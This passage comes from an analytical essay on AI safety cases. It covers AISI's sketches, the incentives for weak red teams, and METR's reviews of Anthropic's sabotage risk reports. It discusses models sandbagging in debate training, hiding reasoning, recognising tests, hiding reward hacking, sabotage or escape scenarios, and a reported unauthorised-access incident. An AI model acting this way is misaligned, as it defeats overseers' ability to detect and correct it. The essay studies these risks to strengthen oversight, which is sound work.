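| Manipulation | July 2025 | Meridian Impact, Cambridge Inference, University of Cambridge | A model manipulating its developer's staff | Tests of manipulation skill and of defences against it |

No author on the cyber, debate, misuse or manipulation sketches listed an AI developer as an employer. Companies have mostly contributed by commenting on other people's drafts and writing their own documents. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gave feedback on the cyber and scheming sketches, and DeepMind later wrote the scheming safety case that outsiders reviewed.

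Newer work has moved towards reusable parts and fuller examples. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the claims, arguments and evidence that an AI safety case may contain, and offers templates for combining them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case for a coding agent at a fictional firm called RobotCorp. It claims only that RobotCorp could argue the agent is safe to deploy once the firm had added the planned controls and gathered the evidence, because the manager who reads the document is deciding whether to pay for more work. An unfinished argument can reasonably inform that decision, although it could not support a release.

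### The UK institute's programme

When AISI announced its safety case programme in August 2024, it wanted to become a hub for research on sketches, with a focus on AI systems that act autonomously or escape human control. Its staff would write sketches, advise other groups writing them, and look for faults in the results.

It had already begun research with two leading AI companies, which it did not name. It was working with Apollo Research on tests that examine a model's internal workings, with Redwood Research on AI control, and with GovAI on the types of evidence a safety case might use. Another unnamed organisation was working on using AI to automate safety research.

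AISI's policy was to publish sketches where possible. If a collaboration was too sensitive, AISI would have several parties with different expertise inspect the work, and would publish the parts and lessons it could. Outsiders can therefore see the sketches AISI chose to release, but not how much the two companies influenced them.

In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (February 2025), Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the institute described how a company might use a finished safety case. A red team would review it before it reached the decision-maker and could send it back to the writer. They thought safety cases were most useful for decisions inside companies, and they listed how to word the top claim among the open questions.

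AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published that May, describes safety case research as continuing across the institute's teams and helping staff choose which experiments to run. Since then the term has almost disappeared from AISI's public work. AISI last filed a blog post under "Safety Cases" in February 2025, and no post title between June 2025 and late October 2026 mentions safety cases. The category misses some relevant posts, since AISI filed its post on the misuse sketch under "Red Team". AISI may also still be working on sketches privately.

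The institute's recent posts are mostly about testing. In July 2026 it described attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally, and in September it reported on the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations. It has also announced grants for 60 projects on AI alignment. In October it set out the technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need. AISI seems to have moved from drafting model arguments to testing real systems and recommending good practice, which makes its role as a judge more important than in 2024.

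### A sketch with empty boxes

In the debate sketch, Buhl and colleagues imagine a company that runs AI experiments using an AI agent slightly better than people at research. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. After about 12 hours it sends back a paper that would have taken people one to two weeks, and the company resets the data centre. The top claim is that the agent is honest enough not to cause unacceptable harm in this setting. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, and they examine most closely the harm the agent could do by sabotaging the research, for example by faking data.

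People would struggle to check such an agent's work, so the company trains it through debate. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a judge decides between them, and the training rewards them accordingly. The hope is that a false answer will lose because the opponent can expose its flaw. In older versions, a dishonest debater could avoid being caught by making an argument so tangled that neither side could find the flaw in a practical amount of time. Buhl and colleagues rely on a newer version, in which one system breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They hope these rules will make tangled arguments lose.

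Four claims support the top claim.

| Supporting claim | Evidence the authors propose | What they say is missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as it can | Further training brings little improvement; a proof that good play does not need unrealistic computing power | A way to show that the agent did not hold back during training |
| An agent that debates well gives wrong answers only rarely | A proof about the rules of debate; trial debates with human judges | Any evidence that small errors in the estimated probabilities leave the result unchanged |
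| The error rate stays low while the company uses the agent | The company keeps training the agent through debate | Protection where even a few errors could do great harm |
| An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm | Expert analysis of how sabotage could happen; a calculation of how many bad actions to expect | An answer to slow sabotage through statements that mislead without being false |

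The last claim depends on how many bad actions the agent can take in a run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it takes 10,000 actions per run, that at most 0.1% are bad, and that it would need 50 bad actions to get a false result past the company's checks. It would average at most ten bad actions per run, well short of 50. If 1% were bad, it could average 100, and the argument would fail. Buhl and colleagues make the calculation cautious by assuming that the agent uses every bad action to do as much damage as it can.

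The first claim has the most serious gap. A model might avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, it might withhold good counterarguments that it did not want people to know about. Its scores would level off, and the engineers would think it had learned to debate as well as it could. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule this out, which they call "a major gap". They also admit that their reason for treating it as the main danger is "mostly a hunch", so they leave the box for that evidence empty.

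The debate safety case sketch leaves a second box empty under the claim that good debaters give correct answers. Training can only bring the agent close to perfect play, so its probability estimates will be slightly wrong, and the argument holds only if those small errors do not change the outcome of a debate. Existing experiments do not help much. Debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but the benefit has not carried over to tests where the debaters had little or no such advantage.

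Buhl and colleagues conclude that the sketch's argument is not strong with current techniques. An executive could learn from the sketch that it would be too early to rely on debate training, but could not use the sketch to approve a system. It is more useful to researchers, because the gaps are specific enough to work on. AISI's staff based the alignment part of their research agenda on the work of writing it.

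### What co-writing adds

Governments and companies know different things about AI risk. Goemans and colleagues note that a developer might overlook some methods of cyberattack because governments keep them secret for national security reasons, and they suggest that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities. They chose their own scenarios with advice from AISI. Without it, three researchers at a nonprofit would have had to rely on public information.

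Officials can also learn from the sketches what to ask companies. The sketch on misuse starts from safeguards that Clymer and colleagues expected leading companies to use, such as filters on requests and answers, account bans, and daily updates when someone finds a way round the filters. It then lists what must be true for a red team's results to show that the risk is low. The red team must be more capable than the amateurs it represents, and the developer must be able to correct a problem within about a month of noticing it. An official who had read the sketch could ask a company for evidence on both points, as well as the number of attacks that succeeded.

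AI developers have taken up safety cases. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind plans to use inability and control arguments to justify releasing models that people might misuse. The paper takes its definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence and cites Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist. This shows that a large company finds safety cases usable, but not that they work.

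Publishing a safety case sketch with its known gaps lets outsiders find more of them, which they could not do if the document stayed between AISI and a company. Goemans and colleagues stated that they had no evidence for some assumptions, including that they had identified all the main reasons why a test might understate a model's skill. Barrett and colleagues then expanded one part of the template, showed that the argument was incomplete, and noted that even their expanded version counted only financial harm. The York researchers criticized the same part.

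### Helping to write and later judging

AISI's work on misuse shows the objection to its double role most clearly. In February 2025 AISI published principles for evaluating safeguards. Three months later its staff co-wrote the misuse sketch, which follows the five steps in those principles. AISI also runs extensive tests of safeguards itself, according to its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. If a company sent AISI a safety case that followed the sketch, AISI would be assessing evidence it had recommended, in a form it had helped design.

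How much co-authorship matters depends on where a safety case's fault lies. The misuse sketch requires the developer to claim that its assistant poses no large-scale risk of the relevant kind except by helping novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. If a company adopts that claim but hires a weak red team, AISI's reviewers would have no special reason to overlook the weakness, since the company chose the team. But if the greater danger comes from a trained group with a million dollars, the safety case would be wrong even if the company's evidence about novices were excellent. The reviewers might be slower to object to that fault, because their colleagues helped write the sketch that focuses on novices.

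AISI tests companies' models by agreement and does not license them, so for now the conflict is mostly hypothetical. It would become more serious if regulators used safety cases to decide whether companies obeyed the law, as Buhl and colleagues proposed in 2024. When AISI staff described how a company should work, they separated the writer from the red team, and the same separation would make sense for AISI.

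Another worry is that companies might steer the standard towards evidence they already have. Goemans and colleagues built the cyber template on tests that major developers were already running, and AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* presents this as an advantage because companies could begin at once. According to the same post, a full safety case would also need evidence about the company's safety culture and staff training. A developer that adopted only the published template could leave this evidence out.

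However, this does not show that companies steered the work. The authors had practical reasons to begin with existing tests. They also warned that a company could abuse the template by choosing tasks that its model does badly, and suggested that outsiders check the choice. The debate sketch also counts against the worry, since it requires evidence that no company has. The sketches do not settle how much risk is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues assume that someone else will decide this, and Clymer and colleagues call the limit T without giving it a value. A company that wanted an easy standard would gain more from influencing that limit than from changing the structure of the argument.

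### A small circle of authors

At least one of Irving, Tomek Korbak and Joshua Clymer co-wrote every sketch in the first table except Anthropic's and the one on manipulation. Korbak and Irving worked at AISI, and Clymer at Redwood Research. Marie Buhl listed GovAI as an employer on the cyber template and, six months later, listed both AISI and GovAI on the debate sketch. These researchers also review one another's drafts. Irving gave detailed feedback on the scheming sketch, and Clymer commented on the debate sketch.

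Author affiliations do not show who paid for each paper, so they cannot support a charge that companies bought a lenient standard. A more ordinary problem with the overlap is that people who work together tend to miss the same things. Feakins and colleagues, who are outside this group, criticize the focus on deployment, and their criticism applies to much of this work. Several rounds of friendly comments within the group had not fixed the problem.

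Adding authors from other organisations may not be enough to ensure that the categories used in sketches are scrutinised. Dassanayake and colleagues don't work for any of the organisations that wrote the earlier sketches, yet they organised theirs around inability, control and trustworthiness, three of the four kinds of argument that Clymer and others had proposed in 2024. They may have judged the categories sound, and a shared vocabulary makes sketches easier to compare, but categories that everyone borrows get less scrutiny with each reuse.

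### How offshore oil divides the work

In Britain's offshore oil industry, the operator writes the safety case, under regulations that date from 1992. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, publishes guidance on those regulations and the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases, but does not write the argument for any platform.

This arrangement reduces the conflict without removing it. Inspectors still apply a standard that their employer wrote, and may be slow to notice a hazard that it omits. But each operator has to work out why its own platform is safe, and different operators will argue in different ways, so inspectors can compare their arguments. A worked example is easier to copy than a standard, and a developer could fill in the boxes of the misuse sketch without asking whether they suit its product.

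Guidance alone would have achieved little for AI in 2024. Offshore engineers already understood fires, explosions and pressure relief valves, so a regulator could leave the method to them. AI researchers had no agreed methods, so someone had to try writing a safety case to find out where the argument failed. As methods improve, AISI could publish the questions it would ask about a safety case and leave the worked arguments to developers and nonprofits. Its October 2026 post on good practice may be a step in that direction.

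### Testing whether the standard has changed

Drafts would provide the most direct evidence that companies had weakened a sketch. If AISI published the versions from before and after companies commented, readers could see whether the authors had removed any demanding requirements and whether they had given a reason. Removing a requirement because it was impossible to meet would be less worrying than removing it because it was expensive.

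Another test would compare reviewers who helped write an AISI template with equally skilled reviewers who did not. Researchers could plant faults in a safety case that follows the template. Some would be in the company's evidence, such as a red team given too little time, and others would be in the template itself, such as a missing type of attacker. If the reviewers who helped write the template found as many of the evidence faults as the other reviewers but fewer of the template faults, AISI could safely review companies' evidence but should let others review the template.

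If a company ran a costly test because a sketch had shown the need for it, that would be a sign that co-writing had strengthened the standard. So would AISI rejecting a safety case that closely followed its own template, or an experiment filling one of the empty boxes in the debate sketch, provided the result could have counted against the claim. The link from that sketch to AISI's research agenda is a modest sign. It shows that the gaps influenced what government researchers chose to study, but not that any developer has yet had to meet a higher standard.

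## Who plays the red team, and the incentive to make it weak

A developer that follows the misuse sketch has to show that its red team was more capable than the amateurs it represents. The number of successful attacks cannot show this, because 300 failures in a row give the same upper bound on the success rate whether the team is made up of novices or experts. An executive can learn from the experts' failures that the safeguards are hard to beat, but novices might have failed against almost any safeguards.

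A developer that wants to release a model benefits when the red team reports few successful attacks, and it can get that result without cheating. A manager might give the red team two weeks instead of six, assign whoever is free, or rule out a line of attack as unrealistic. Each decision may be reasonable given the cost, but an executive who reads only "300 attempts, no successes" will not know about any of them. The engineers also lose, because a weak red team finds fewer faults for them to fix.

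### The candidates

A developer can use its own staff as the red team, hire contractors, invite a government institute, or let a nonprofit's researchers work inside the company. Any of these can also direct an AI model to carry out the attacks.

| Red team | Skill and access | Cost, and who pays | Gain from finding faults | Gain from finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Know the system well and can see most of it, but may share its builders' assumptions | Salaries, paid by the developer | A safer product and credit from engineers | An earlier release and easier relations with colleagues |
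| Paid contractors | Skill varies; the contract sets their access | Fees, usually paid by the developer | A reputation for skill, perhaps a bonus | A satisfied client who may hire them again |
| Government institute | May know about threats that governments keep secret; usually needs the company's consent | Public money | Evidence that its work is needed | Continued cooperation from the company |
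| Embedded nonprofit | Skilled outsiders with access close to an employee's, often for a short time | Donations, plus the time of company staff | Attention and funding | An invitation to return |
| AI model directed by any of these | Fast and cheap to repeat, but may refuse the task or lack strategic judgement | Computing, paid by whoever directs it | The same as for its directors | The same as for its directors; a hostile model could also keep a weakness for later |

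Employees know where to look for weaknesses, and one who has seen the monitoring software fail in ordinary use may find in a day a flaw that would take an outsider a month. Outsiders are more likely to try something the builders never considered, which is one reason the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives for using them. But giving them access creates risks. In 2026 OpenAI reported incidents in outside testers' environments, including a misconfiguration that let models reach the public internet, and promised to review its approach.

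AI attackers are attractive because they can make thousands of attempts, but those attempts may not be good. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents in early 2026 could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They did much worse at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of an adversary, which are the skills a red team needs. Models have improved quickly since then, so a developer would have to check whether this is still true of the model it uses.

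Someone can also weaken an AI attacker just by limiting how much text it can process. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites AISI tests on simulated computer networks in which raising that limit tenfold improved a model's performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit tested. A developer that stopped at the lower limit would have accurately measured a weaker attacker.

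### Rewards for finding danger

Outsiders may also have reasons to overstate the danger. A frightening finding may bring a nonprofit donors and press coverage, or help a government institute defend its budget. METR's progress report, which thanks its donors, highlights a newspaper profile alongside its findings about dangerous behaviour. But the report also concludes that AI agents could not have hidden a large unauthorised operation from a company that was actively investigating. A group that only wanted to alarm its donors would have had little reason to include such a reassuring conclusion.

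METR also feels pressure to go easy on developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents inside four companies, acknowledges that METR's work depends on good relations with developers. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it seldom contested redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, but its account suggests that an outsider who depends on a company's invitation has some of the same reasons for restraint as a contractor paid by the company.

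It is easier to catch a red team exaggerating its success than to catch one that didn't try hard. If a team reports that it got past the safeguards, the developer's engineers can ask for the records and repeat the attack. But if it reports that it tried hard and failed, repeating its attacks won't reveal the ones it didn't try. Exaggeration is harder to check when the dispute is about whether the attack was realistic. OpenAI warns that a test can overstate a problem if the attackers have too large a budget, and a developer and a red team may honestly disagree about what is too large.

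Developers can use the incentive to find danger by paying for faults. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* invites outsiders to report ways of making its AI agents do harm. For one class of attack, in which a third party hijacks a user's agent, the behaviour must be reproducible at least half the time. This rule filters out flukes and makes exaggeration difficult. It would be too strict for a control evaluation, because a hostile model with many chances to cause harm could succeed with an attack that works once in 100 attempts.

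### Who tested AI systems in 2025 and 2026, and on what terms

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and another private laboratory, Pattern Labs. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), published that November, sets out its terms. The company offers every outside assessor money or free use of its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the result. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, to protect confidential information and check the facts.

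Paying testers regardless of the result removes the most direct reason to go easy on a system. A testing laboratory that wants more work still has a reason to please its client, and readers cannot compare an approved publication with the draft. OpenAI has given testers more access than a company would if it were trying to arrange an easy test. It gave some testers versions of its models with fewer safeguards and let others read the models' reasoning.

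At least one outside red team has produced a result awkward for the developer. AISI's experts tested the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks, and found a way past them that worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI described this result in its playbook and recommended that testers use the strongest attack a realistic opponent could make within a stated budget. But these safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing a model, so the test provides little evidence of how well anyone can imitate a hostile model.

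There are fewer public examples of red teams that stood in for the model. One is AISI's July 2026 work on the monitors that companies use internally. METR also placed a researcher inside Anthropic for three weeks in 2026 to act as a red team, in a project that an Anthropic employee started.

METR's wider assessment, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had looser terms than OpenAI's usual contracts. The companies could not veto the public report, but they saw a draft a week before publication and could remove non-public information about themselves. Any of them could also have withdrawn without the public finding out, so a count of favourable results may leave out companies that expected bad ones.

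### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

American nuclear regulators faced a similar staffing problem two decades ago. Since 1982 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run mock attacks on power plants, in which teams of attackers try to reach and damage safety equipment while the plant's guards try to stop them. In the 1990s the industry supplied the attackers, who were police officers, guards from other plants, or even guards from the plant under test. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the NRC ran trial exercises and found that these teams did not always attack as well as a trained enemy would.

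The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) describes how the agency chose a replacement. Industry representatives opposed a single standing team because, with practice, it might become better than the enemy that plants had to be able to defeat. NRC staff still recommended one, drawn from the industry's own guards. An NRC team would have required 40 new employees, and members of an industry team could return to their plants after two or three years and train the guards there. That was a good reason if the aim was to improve security, but the test was weaker as advice to the public because the industry would supply its own testers.

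In 2004 the industry's trade body gave the contract to Wackenhut, a company that guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants. POGO, a watchdog group, called this a "blatant conflict of interest", and some members of Congress made the same criticism in milder terms. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates federal agencies for Congress. In his testimony for the GAO, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Wells (2004) questioned whether the attackers would be independent.

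Wells also described a test the year before at a government nuclear site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where guards from the same company had received unusually high scores. Investigators found signs that the guards had cheated, and that guards there may have been cheating since the mid-1980s. They had allegedly studied the attack plans beforehand and disabled the sensors that recorded when an attacker "shot" them. The case shows that a test can lose much of its value if the defenders learn the plan. It does not show that Wackenhut's attackers would go easy on anyone, because the suspects at Oak Ridge were defenders.

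Wackenhut agreed to several safeguards. The attackers' manager would report directly to the chief executive, not to the head of the guarding business. About a third of the attackers came from other security firms, and nobody attacked the plant where they normally worked. The NRC chose the targets, approved the attack plans, sent contractors to follow the attackers, and judged the result. The inspector general's staff watched exercises at three plants and saw no sign of leaked plans, but concluded that nobody could guarantee a complete separation between Wackenhut's guards and its attackers. The company's commitments were voluntary, and in March 2006 the manager who was supposed to keep the two sides apart moved to another job at Wackenhut.

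A red team with a conflict of interest can still find serious faults. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the NRC had tested 20 of 65 sites under the new programme by November 2005. At one site, some or all of the attackers got into the protected area in all three mock attacks, and they may have reached their targets in two. The owner told GAO that it spent $37 million on security over the next six months, and the NRC judged the site's defence adequate in a second test.

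GAO also noticed problems unrelated to who employed the attackers. Before one mock attack, an employee made gestures that may have revealed the targets to the guards. The attacks GAO watched usually began soon after the agreed start time, so guards could guess when to be ready.

These findings leave open whether the attackers tried equally hard everywhere. The obvious check would have been to compare their success at plants Wackenhut guarded with their success at plants its competitors guarded, but the inspector general did not report such a comparison.

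The industry may also have influenced how strong the attackers were allowed to be. The NRC describes the enemy that plants must be able to defeat, including its numbers and weapons. After the industry objected to a draft, NRC staff removed some of the weapons. Officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence, but GAO thought the process made it look as though the industry's view of what was affordable had shaped the threat. Even a skilled red team is of limited use if the enemy it plays is defined as too weak. An AI test that assumes the attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 could have the same problem.

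AI companies have no equivalent of the NRC, which could require a nuclear plant to fix a fault and kept inspectors on site until it did. They mostly arrange their own tests, so a conflict of interest is likely to matter more than at nuclear plants. However, a red team can attack copies of an AI system hundreds of times, while a nuclear plant faces a few staged attacks every three years. People can imitate terrorists fairly well, but nobody knows how closely a human team or a current AI model resembles a future model that is trying to cause harm.

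### Millennium Challenge 2002

Organisers can make a strong red team ineffective by changing the rules. Millennium Challenge was an American military exercise that tested a new way of fighting short, decisive wars. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* counts more than 13,500 participants at 25 locations. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, calls it the most ambitious and costly American military simulation up to then. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red force.

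Early in the exercise, Van Riper launched a surprise attack on a fleet of 16 American ships, according to OODA Loop, a security news site. His *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) describes what followed. A retired naval officer who assessed the simulated damage judged that the Americans had lost several major warships and amphibious ships. The controllers ruled that the Americans had lost four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. They reached this ruling by working backwards from the number of ships the American side needed to continue.

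From 29 July the exercise director sent orders to the red force without going through Van Riper. Controllers had red air defences switch on their radar so that the Americans could strike them. They scripted the surrender of red troops on two of four disputed islands. When the Americans could not find the red commander in the simulation, controllers scripted his location every day until his planned death on 9 August. The American side also fired 67 more missile interceptors than it could have had by 2007, the year the exercise was set.

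*IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006) quotes a briefing in which General Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, defended the exercise as "first and foremost" an experiment. Some of the restrictions had a practical purpose, because real troops were taking part in live events on a fixed schedule and the exercise could not continue if most of the fleet had sunk. Van Riper was an unhappy participant, so readers might discount some of his account, but the command later conceded that the scripting had ensured an American victory.

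Restoring the fleet was reasonable if the purpose was to give thousands of people more practice. But it would have been wrong to treat the rest of the exercise as evidence that the new way of fighting worked against an enemy free to choose its own actions. Similarly, if a red team beats an AI developer's safeguards on the first morning, the engineers can restore the system and let the team look for other faults, but the executive still needs to know that the safeguards were beaten that morning.

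AI red teams could copy a practice from Van Riper's report, in which he listed the restrictions on his force and rated how much each would affect the conclusions. He thought the one-sided news coverage in the simulation would have only a minor effect, the ban on starting major attacks at night a significant one, and the loss of a free-thinking enemy a very significant one. Anyone deciding whether to adopt the new way of fighting would have needed that list. The Pentagon released part of the report to the public only after an eleven-year request, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low Tech Warfare* (2024), which puts the cost of the exercise at $250 million.

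Some restrictions on the red team are reasonable in an AI test. If the real model could not enter the server room, the red team should not enter it either. A restriction is more suspicious if the organisers add it after the red team has started winning. Developers have less excuse for doing this than the military did, since they can usually restart a test without recalling a fleet or thousands of troops.

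### How to judge a red team's strength

The simplest check on a red team is to ask what it had to work with. A developer could disclose how many people took part, how experienced they were, how many hours they spent, what they knew about the safeguards, and what the rules forbade. OpenAI recommends that outside testers report their budget, number of attempts, tools, and the exact system they tested. A developer can disclose most of this without revealing how any attack worked.

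It also helps to know when the team found each fault. Suppose one team finds eight faults in its first week, three in its second, one in its third and none in its fourth. Another finds three a week for four weeks. Both find 12, but the second team probably still had many left to find when the test ended. The first team may have found most of the faults it could find, although a more skilled team might have found others.

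A red team's hours and experience don't show how hard it tried. To check, someone outside the team can plant faults in the test system and count how many the team finds. If it finds seven of ten planted faults, it may have found about 70% of the real ones too. If it also found 14 real faults, there would be about 20 real faults in total. The estimate is rough because a team that finds seven of ten could have a true detection rate between about 35% and 93%. The 70% will also be too high if the planted faults are easier to find than the real ones. The engineers must remove the planted faults before anyone uses the system.

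A third method needs no planted faults. Two teams attack the same version of the system without speaking to each other, and the engineers repair nothing until both have finished. Suppose the first team finds 12 weaknesses, the second finds ten, and six appear on both lists. The first team found six of the second team's ten, which suggests that it finds about 60% of the weaknesses there are. If its 12 are 60% of the total, the total is 20:

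12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different weaknesses out of an estimated 20, so about four remain unknown. The estimate is sensitive to how many weaknesses both teams found. With five in common it would be 24, and with seven about 17.

The calculation assumes that each team is no more likely to find a weakness the other team found than one it missed. In practice some weaknesses are easy to find, and both teams will tend to find them. Suppose the system has eight easy weaknesses and 32 hard ones. The first team finds all eight easy ones and the second finds six of them. Each team also finds four hard ones, and none of these match. (If each team's four were a random selection from the 32, this would happen more than half the time.) The lists again contain 12 and ten weaknesses with six in common, and the formula again gives 20, but the true total is 40. The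 engineers would think four weaknesses remained when there were 24.

Two teams with similar training are especially likely to make this mistake. Pairing the developer's own engineers with outsiders who work differently would be better. But if the teams concentrate on different parts of the system, they will find fewer of the same weaknesses, and the formula will overestimate the total. The formula also counts every weakness equally, though an executive would rather have ten trivial ones left than one that lets a model disable its monitors.

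### Finding out whether AI red teams are too weak

A direct way to test whether a red team was too weak would be to have a stronger team attack the same system. Suppose a company's usual team succeeded in two of 400 attempts. A new team, chosen and paid by someone other than the developer, would attack the same version of the system with ten times as many hours, full information about the safeguards and a payment for each serious fault. If the new team succeeded in three or four of 400 attempts, the difference could easily be chance, and the usual team was probably strong enough. If it succeeded in 40, the company's earlier estimate of how often attacks succeed was far too low.

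A large difference could mean that the usual team lacked resources or that it held back to please the company. To find out which, researchers could recruit people of equal skill, randomly divide them into two groups, and give both the same hours and access. The developer would pay one group and decide whether to hire it again, while an independent funder would pay the other and reward it for finding serious faults. If both groups found about as many reproducible faults, developers could keep using their own contractors and give them more time. If the independently paid group found many more, extra time would not be enough, and someone other than the developer should choose the red team.

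One company's results would be weak evidence about the others, so several companies would have to take part and agree in advance to publish whatever the stronger red teams found. The comparison would be unreliable if a company could silently withdraw after seeing its result.

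## Whether company risk reports claim more than their evidence supports

A developer with a strong red team can still overstate what its tests show when it writes up the results. Most of the public evidence on this comes from Anthropic's reports, because Anthropic publishes them and METR publishes reviews of them. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's reports are worse than other companies' documents.

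| Anthropic report | Risk | Anthropic's rating | METR's view of the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Sabotage by that model | Very low but not negligible | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
| Risk report, February 2026 | AI automating research | Very low | Agreed, but because of other evidence |
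| Risk report, August 2026 | Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Low | Agreed, but questioned the method |
| Risk report, August 2026 | AI automating research | Low | Agreed, but thought the models might already have crossed a warning threshold |

METR agreed with all five ratings, so the dispute is about the rigour of the arguments for them. An executive should still worry when a true conclusion has weak support, because the same kind of argument could be used to support a false one next time.

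A company's risk report might claim more than its evidence supports because staff argue for the answer the company wants, because they lack time to check, or because the available evidence is too weak for anyone to be sure. If staff are arguing for the company's preferred answer, their mistakes should make the company look safer, and the company should be slow to correct them. If staff are rushed, their mistakes should be easy to find on a second look, and they should readily fix them. If the evidence is really uncertain, informed people with no stake in the answer should disagree about it too.

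### Hidden reasoning in the 2025 pilot

Anthropic wrote its first sabotage report as practice for duties it might later have under its safety policy, according to its announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that help cause a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen. In some, the model would spoil safety research, plant hidden flaws in code, or corrupt the training data of later models. In others, it would leak secrets, escape the company's control, or distort decisions inside another AI developer or a government.

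Three general claims counted against all nine. Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. It could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, even when asked to. And it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that were consistent across conversations.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR graded 16 of Anthropic's claims. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two, which concerned hidden reasoning and stable goals. None of its objections was serious enough to overturn the report's conclusion.

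Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and people can read that text for signs of bad intentions. Anthropic argued that a deceptive strategy would have required planning that Opus 4 could not do without writing it down. METR's main objection was that some deception might need no planning, because training could teach a model to recognise a test, or to conceal a bad aim, as a kind of instinct.

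The claim that Opus 4 lacked dangerous goals is also weaker if the model could silently recognise tests. Much of Anthropic's evidence came from tests of its behaviour, and the model might have behaved well only because it recognised them. METR thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule this out, but still considered the danger unlikely, given Opus 4's limited abilities and people's experience with earlier models.

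Bloomfield and Rushby ask of any evidence whether it would fit the opposite claim equally well, and another of Anthropic's arguments does badly on this test. Models sometimes cheat during training to get a high score, and Anthropic had trained Opus 4 against the cheating it caught. It found that cheating in the model's code and mentions of cheating in its written reasoning had declined at the same rate. Anthropic argued that the mentions would have declined faster if the model had been learning to hide its cheating. METR did not think it was obvious what rates to expect in either case.

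Anthropic had also told METR at first that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad thoughts may learn to stop writing them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the report even though this weakened its own case, so the original claim looks more like a result of haste than of advocacy.

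Anthropic fixed other faults during the review. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, some of them new. The three significant issues in the final version were silent deception, models recognising tests, and Anthropic's failure to explain how it had judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. Anthropic might have resolved the last with more time, but the first two were harder because nobody had a dependable way to detect reasoning that a model does not write down.

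### Opus 4.6 and the evidence from public use

METR had more doubts about the supporting arguments in the next sabotage report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it found weak reasoning in several places and thought some supporting claims needed more analysis and experiments.

The biggest problem was again that the model might recognise when it was being tested. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, which suggested that there might be more. With Opus 4, METR could set such doubts aside partly because the model was not very capable. That reason weakens as models improve, so the same gap in the evidence matters more.

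METR added that its confidence came partly from Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An executive deciding whether to release a model does not have that evidence yet. Weeks of public use would probably expose a model that misbehaves often, but a model that misbehaves only when a rare opportunity arises would look harmless until then.

Neither Anthropic nor METR knew at the time about an incident in January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test, after a misconfiguration gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains why the company took so long to find it. In July, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents, using a quick method so that it could disclose them soon. In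 August, while gathering records for METR, staff noticed that the scan had missed some transcripts, which contained the January incident, the fourth to be found.

Anthropic itself attributes this to haste, and its later search is consistent with that. It searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before, and found nothing else as serious. The incident happened in a test, so it does not contradict METR's remark about public use. But it shows that a company can report "no major incidents" in good faith because it has not looked hard enough. METR had already advised Anthropic in 2025 to put more effort into finding and recording incidents.

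### A staff survey with a missing answer

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. In its harshest verdict, METR concluded in May 2026 that the section making this argument did not adequately support it.

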